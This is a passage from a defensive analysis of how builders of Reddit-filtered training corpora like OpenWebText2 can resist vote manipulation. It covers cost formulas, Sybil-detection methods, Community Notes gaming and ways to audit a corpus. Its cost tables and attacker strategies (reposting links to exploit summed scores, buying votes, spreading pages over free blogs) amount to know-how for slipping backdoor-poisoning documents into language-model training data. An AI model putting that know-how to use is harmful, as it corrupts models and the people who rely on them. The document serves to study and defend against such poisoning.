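A dataset builder can make manipulation more expensive by raising a term in the cost formula, such as the number of votes an attacker needs or the price of each account. Most of these changes also exclude good pages, and some require voting records that only the platform has.

### Changes to the rule

A builder who adds up scores across submissions, as EleutherAI did, can start by leaving out Reddit's automatic votes. The rule then becomes

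(s₁ − 1) + (s₂ − 1) + … + (sₙ − 1) ≥ 2

Three posts that nobody but the poster voted for now add up to 0, so the attacker again has to arrange two votes. The builder needs no new data but loses pages that passed mainly because several real people posted them.

Raising the threshold increases T, and again uses data the builder already has. At a threshold of 10, the attacker needs nine votes instead of two, which raises the cost from 4 cents to 18 at the sellers' price. Many of the pages this removes will be good ones from small communities, where few people vote.

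To protect those communities, a builder can compare each post's score with the usual scores in its subreddit. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes a study of reposted pictures that compared each post's score with its community's average. Communities differ widely in how many votes they receive. At the end of 2012, the top 20 subreddits received more than 70% of all votes on submissions, according to *Evolution of Reddit* (2014).

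A relative rule might keep the top 30% of posts in each subreddit. The builder can calculate the cutoff from an archive that includes the rejected posts. This rule raises the threshold T in busy subreddits but lowers it in quiet ones, so an attacker can post in a quiet one. He could also open his own subreddit and fill it with posts that have a score of 1. Adding a fixed minimum score of 3 prevents this, but the cheapest attack then costs the same as it would with the fixed minimum alone.

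Requiring support from two subreddits increases the number of votes a manipulator needs, and requiring two submitters increases what the manipulator must spend on accounts. Neither rule guarantees independent support, because one person can own both accounts and post in both subreddits. The two-submitter rule also excludes every good page that only one person posted, which favors large publishers. OpenWebText2 lists the subreddits for each page, but a dataset builder has to look up the submitters in a Reddit archive.

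A cap on pages per submitter reduces m, the number of pages an attacker can post from one account, but it also excludes good links from people who post a lot. A cap per domain raises w, because the attacker has to spread his pages over more websites, but only if the cap is low. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoor, so under a cap of 1,000 pages per domain, all of them could still sit on one domain. That same cap would remove more than 99% of the BBC's roughly 120,000 pages in OpenWebText.

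The builder could instead cap only the pages that barely passed, for example by accepting at most ten pages with scores below 10 from each domain. This is harder to apply to blogging platforms, where thousands of unrelated writers share one domain. If the builder counts each blog separately, the attacker can open more blogs, often for free.

Reading scores several weeks after posting reduces σ, the share of bought votes that still count. Few good pages should drop out, because scores change little after the first two days. A builder who reads the scores twice can use the lower one and also see which posts lost votes. But in NATO StratCom's tests on other platforms, 43% to 100% of fake engagement survived four weeks, so waiting may less than triple the number of votes an attacker needs. The builder also needs access to Reddit on the later date, and outsiders are losing that access.

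A builder can also ignore votes on posts that moderators removed. The attacker then has to pay for another post and more votes, though he can reuse the page. The builder should discard only the post, not the page, because moderators also remove good links, for example when the title breaks a rule. Otherwise, anyone could get a page excluded by posting it where it breaks the rules. Moderators won't remove the attacker's post if he runs the subreddit himself. An archive that copied the post early may not record its removal, so the builder also has to check the post's status later.

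A content filter applied after the vote filter needs no data from Reddit. It can raise w by forcing the attacker to write better pages, and each page it rejects wastes the votes bought for that page. It can also exclude good writing that differs from the examples it was trained on, as Gururangan and colleagues found with rural school newspapers. If the filter is public, the attacker can test pages before buying any votes.

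The table applies these changes one at a time to a threshold of 3 on a single submission, for the earlier low-cost and high-cost cases. It assumes a domain costs $10, 43% of votes survive four weeks, moderators remove one post in five, and the content filter rejects half of the attacker's pages.

| Change | Cost per page, low-cost case | Cost per page, high-cost case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.07 | $11.36 |
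| Threshold of 10 | $0.21 | $14.16 |
| Relative threshold with a minimum of 3 | $0.07 | $11.36 |
| Score of 3 in each of two subreddits | $0.12 | $12.16 |
| One page per submitter | $0.15 | $11.36 |
| Ten pages per domain | $1.07 | $12.36 |
| Scores read after four weeks | $0.12 | $11.49 |
| Posts removed by moderators ignored | $0.08 | $11.69 |
| Content filter | $0.14 | $22.71 |

The domain cap raises the attacker's cost most if software writes the pages and the attacker can't use free blogs. If a person writes the pages, the content filter raises the cost most, because each rejected page wastes $10 of work. But even at $22.71 a page, 250 pages would cost less than $6,000.

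### Two rules compared

Combining several changes raises the price further. For example, one builder might accept a page if the scores of all its submissions total at least 3, while another might require a score of at least 10 in each of two subreddits, 30 days after posting.

Under the summed rule, the attacker posts the link three times and buys no votes. Under the stricter rule, he posts it twice and needs nine surviving votes on each post, or 18 in total. In the low-cost case, all his votes survive the 30 days. In the high-cost case, 43% survive, and he needs a separate account for each page, which he uses for all of that page's posts.

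| Cost per page | Summed rule, low | Summed rule, high | Stricter rule, low | Stricter rule, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | $0 | $0 | $0.36 | $8.37 |
| Accounts | $0.03 | $0.56 | $0.02 | $0.56 |
| Writing and hosting | $0.02 | $10.00 | $0.02 | $10.00 |
| Total | $0.05 | $10.56 | $0.40 | $18.93 |

For 250 pages, the stricter rule raises the attacker's cost from $12 to $100 in the low-cost case, about eight times as much, and from about $2,600 to $4,700 in the high-cost case, 1.8 times as much. The last column assumes that the average share of votes survives. If votes disappear independently and the attacker wants a 90% chance that both posts keep at least nine, he needs about 60 votes, which raises the cost to around $22.60 a page.

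The builder also has to know how many good pages the stricter rule loses. OpenWebText2's raw release can give a rough count of the pages that pass one rule but fail the other, although its scores are not 30-day readings. Blind ratings of random samples from each rule would show how many of those pages are good. The loss is then

loss = 1 − good pages accepted by the stricter rule / good pages accepted by the summed rule

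Suppose the summed rule accepts 1,000 pages, of which 600 are good, and the stricter rule accepts only 50 of those pages, including 40 good ones. The share of good pages rises from 60% to 80%, but the builder loses 93% of the good pages. Testing the higher threshold, the second subreddit and the delay separately would show whether one of them causes most of the loss while adding little to the attacker's costs.

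### Weighting votes and finding fake accounts

Reddit can use stronger methods because it has records of who cast each vote. An outside dataset builder would need those records, or scores that Reddit had already corrected.

A filter could weight votes by the voter's history, so that a new account's vote counts for a tenth of an established account's. This raises p, the price of a useful vote, but sellers advertise an account from 2022 for only six times the price of a new one, and a buyer can vote with it many times. The weighting also discounts votes from honest newcomers.

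Tran, Min and colleagues point out in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* that if a system rewards good behavior, an attacker can earn a good reputation by voting sensibly on things he doesn't care about. They prefer to use only negative feedback, which reduces an attacker's influence after a trusted person identifies his votes as bogus.

Other methods look at how accounts are connected. "Sybil" is the usual term for a fake identity that someone creates to gain extra influence. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe SybilRank, which relies on the fact that fake accounts usually have few real friends. The operator checks some accounts by hand and divides a fixed amount of trust among the real ones. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares. The trust of account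 v after round i is

Tᵢ(v) = sum of Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u) over all friends u of v

where deg(u) is the number of friends u has. After a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts, the operator stops and ranks accounts by T(v) / deg(v). Accounts at the bottom are the most suspicious.

Stopping the rounds early is essential because trust takes time to reach fake accounts. In an example by Cao and colleagues, one friendship connects five real accounts to four fake ones. After four rounds, the fake accounts have 98 of the 648 units of trust. If the rounds continued until the amounts stopped changing, the fake accounts would have 297, and the ranking could no longer separate them from the real ones.

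If the attacker's g friendships with real users are random and real users are well connected, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows no faster than g × log n. The attacker therefore has to befriend more real users to get more fakes past the ranking, because creating more accounts isn't enough.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports. Among accounts ranked above those 200,000, the share of fakes fell sharply to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. SybilRank also works less well if fakes befriend users close to the accounts that receive the initial trust.

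Later methods try to deal with fake accounts that have befriended real users. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) adds negative feedback from users. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, and reports up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. But Reddit is organized around subreddits rather than mutual friendships, so it has no obvious network to run these methods on. The methods also wouldn't identify real people who sell their votes.

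SumUp, a system by Tran and colleagues, applies a similar idea to votes. It counts a vote only if it can find a path of trust links from a trusted account to the voter. Away from the trusted account, each link can carry only one vote, so a thousand fake accounts behind one link usually get one vote in total. This works well against large numbers of fakes, but at a threshold of 3 an attacker needs only two such links.

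In a test on Digg, a news site where users voted on links and could follow each other, SumUp was expected to count at least 90% of the votes on a normal article. It counted fewer than half on 800 of about 137,000 popular articles. An inspection of 30 of the 800 found no obvious attack on 15. Ten of the 30 had an unusual number of voters who had registered that same day. About 12% of all votes on Digg came from accounts outside the main network of followers, so a rule like this also discards votes from real people with few connections.

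Platforms can also look for groups of accounts that vote together, as He and colleagues did to find fake accounts on GitHub. The researchers could do this from outside the company because GitHub publishes who starred what. Their tool uses CopyCatch, a search method that Facebook deployed against fake likes. The tool starts from individual repositories and repeatedly adjusts a time window to find the largest group of accounts that starred the same repositories within that window.

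Group detection raises *a* by making it risky to reuse accounts, but small orders can escape it. He et al. also found that fake accounts star popular projects as camouflage, so the builder shouldn't discard everything a suspicious account supports. Even if they were right about 99% of the repositories they linked to campaigns, they would have wrongly linked about 180. A builder who can't see who voted can run a similar search on submitters, whose names are in Reddit archives.

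### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Contributors write short notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note only if people with different views find it helpful. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, its core algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

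rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to politics. If only one side likes a note, fᵤ × fₙ accounts for its high ratings. The term iₙ is the remaining support, and it must exceed 0.40 before X shows the note. Reddit could score links in the same way, so that no single group of like-minded users could get a page accepted.

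An attacker can imitate disagreement, though, by having some accounts rate old notes as one side would and others as the other side would, then using all of them to support his own note. In a simulation, 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each ended up spread across most of the scale. With accounts like these, fewer than ten ratings were enough to push 7% of the notes with below-median scores past 0.40.

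Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten such ratings would cost $30.50, based on $3 per account for a month of phone service and 5 cents per rating. The estimate doesn't seem to include the ratings that give the accounts their apparent views, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account. $30.50 is already more than 700 times the price of two Reddit votes, but nearly all of it pays for phone numbers that X accepts. Asking Reddit voters for such a phone number would raise the price without modeling their views, but would exclude people who want to stay anonymous.

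An attacker could spread the cost of the accounts by reusing them, but X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

X has since added another check, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings from contributors it had asked to rate, and doesn't show the note if this score differs too much from the original. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of $3,000. Reddit could likewise show new links to randomly chosen users and count only their votes. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in presenting the check as effective, but X publishes its code and ratings for others to examine.

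The loss of good material may be severe. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated ratings. When every rater rated every note, it published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it left more than 40% of them unpublished, even though all the raters were honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of them.

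Those realistic simulations had about 92 ratings per note. Reddit submissions averaged about ten votes in Mills's data from 2009, and nearly half had only the automatic vote. For most links, the algorithm would have too few votes to estimate anything useful. It could still be worth using on controversial pages with many votes, which are most likely to attract a brigade.

### Auditing an existing corpus

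Anyone with a copy of OpenWebText2 can look for signs of manipulation in the metadata that EleutherAI stored with each page. They should use the raw release, because the filtered one has no pages below the threshold to compare against.

The audit can begin with the number of pages exactly at the threshold of 3. Let N₂, N₃ and N₄ be the numbers of pages with scores of 2, 3 and 4. If these numbers fall by a steady proportion from one score to the next, N₃ should be close to √(N₂ × N₄). For example, with 100,000 pages at 2 and 64,000 at 4, the auditor would expect about 80,000 at 3, and 90,000 would be suspicious. The comparison should use only pages submitted once, because automatic votes inflate the totals of pages submitted more than once.

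A surplus at 3 can have an innocent cause, such as people asking two friends to vote for their posts. Outsiders had little reason to aim for 3 before OpenAI published its rule in February 2019. The corpus runs to April 2020, so it includes posts from after publication. A surplus that appears only in those later posts would be more suspicious, provided that Reddit and the archive recorded scores the same way throughout.

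The auditor can also look for domains with unusually many pages that barely passed. Suppose 20% of all accepted pages have a score of exactly 3. A domain with 200 accepted pages should have about 40 pages with that score, with a standard deviation of about 6 if the pages are independent. A domain where 150 of the 200 scored 3 deserves a closer look, but it may belong to a blogger who posts every article in a small subreddit with a few loyal readers.

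An auditor can use posting times to spot possible attempts to exploit the summed rule, such as three posts of the same link within minutes that all stayed at a score of 1. Enthusiastic users and news bots also post this way, so the auditor should check whether the pattern is unusually common for one domain.

The auditor can also look up who submitted the links. If a few accounts submitted most of the links to a domain, they may work for its owner or just like the site.

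Vijeh's 2026 analysis of knife subreddits, *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, shows how hard it is to tell paid recommendations from ordinary opinions. He searched 51,129 comments from six subreddits for disguised paid recommendations. From the 987 accounts with at least ten comments, he picked out the 5% that mentioned brands most heavily, giving extra weight to accounts that named the same brand each time. He then counted how often these 49 accounts mentioned brands in threads where someone wanted advice on what to buy.

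Vijeh randomly reassigned the account names among all the brand mentions 1,000 times to estimate what chance would produce. Each account kept its number of mentions, but the threads changed. The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 brand mentions in buying threads, compared with 7.9% expected by chance, a difference of about 50 mentions. For one brand, their share was 31%, compared with an expected 8%.

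That concentration doesn't prove anyone paid for the comments. Devoted fans, or a maker's employees posting in their own time, could produce the same pattern. The accounts were typically 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 subreddits, much like a comparison group. But that similarity doesn't rule out payment, because one seller advertises accounts that are "aged and manually warmed" before they mention a brand. Outsiders can recalculate the figures for buying threads but not the comparison of account histories, because Vijeh did not publish the usernames.

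The timing of the data also changed the result. Vijeh's program first saved comments shortly after each post appeared, and he found no clear difference. When he collected comments again from posts more than 48 hours old, he had more than twice as many, and the pattern emerged. An auditor who relies on an early snapshot could also miss a real pattern.

Finally, the auditor can compare the stored scores with a later reading, if one is available. A page whose score fell from 3 to 1 may have lost bought votes, but real users may have voted it down, or Reddit's blurring may have changed the number. The auditor should therefore check whether scores fell more often for one domain's posts than for other posts from the same subreddit and month. If 70% of the domain's posts fell below the threshold, compared with 10% of the other posts, ordinary downvotes become a less likely explanation.

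A builder can act on weaker evidence than a platform needs to ban someone. Dropping 200 suspicious pages barely changes a corpus of 17 million, even if half of the 200 are legitimate. But dropping every page that shows any one of these signs will hurt small sites most, because their pages often pass with few votes and few submitters.
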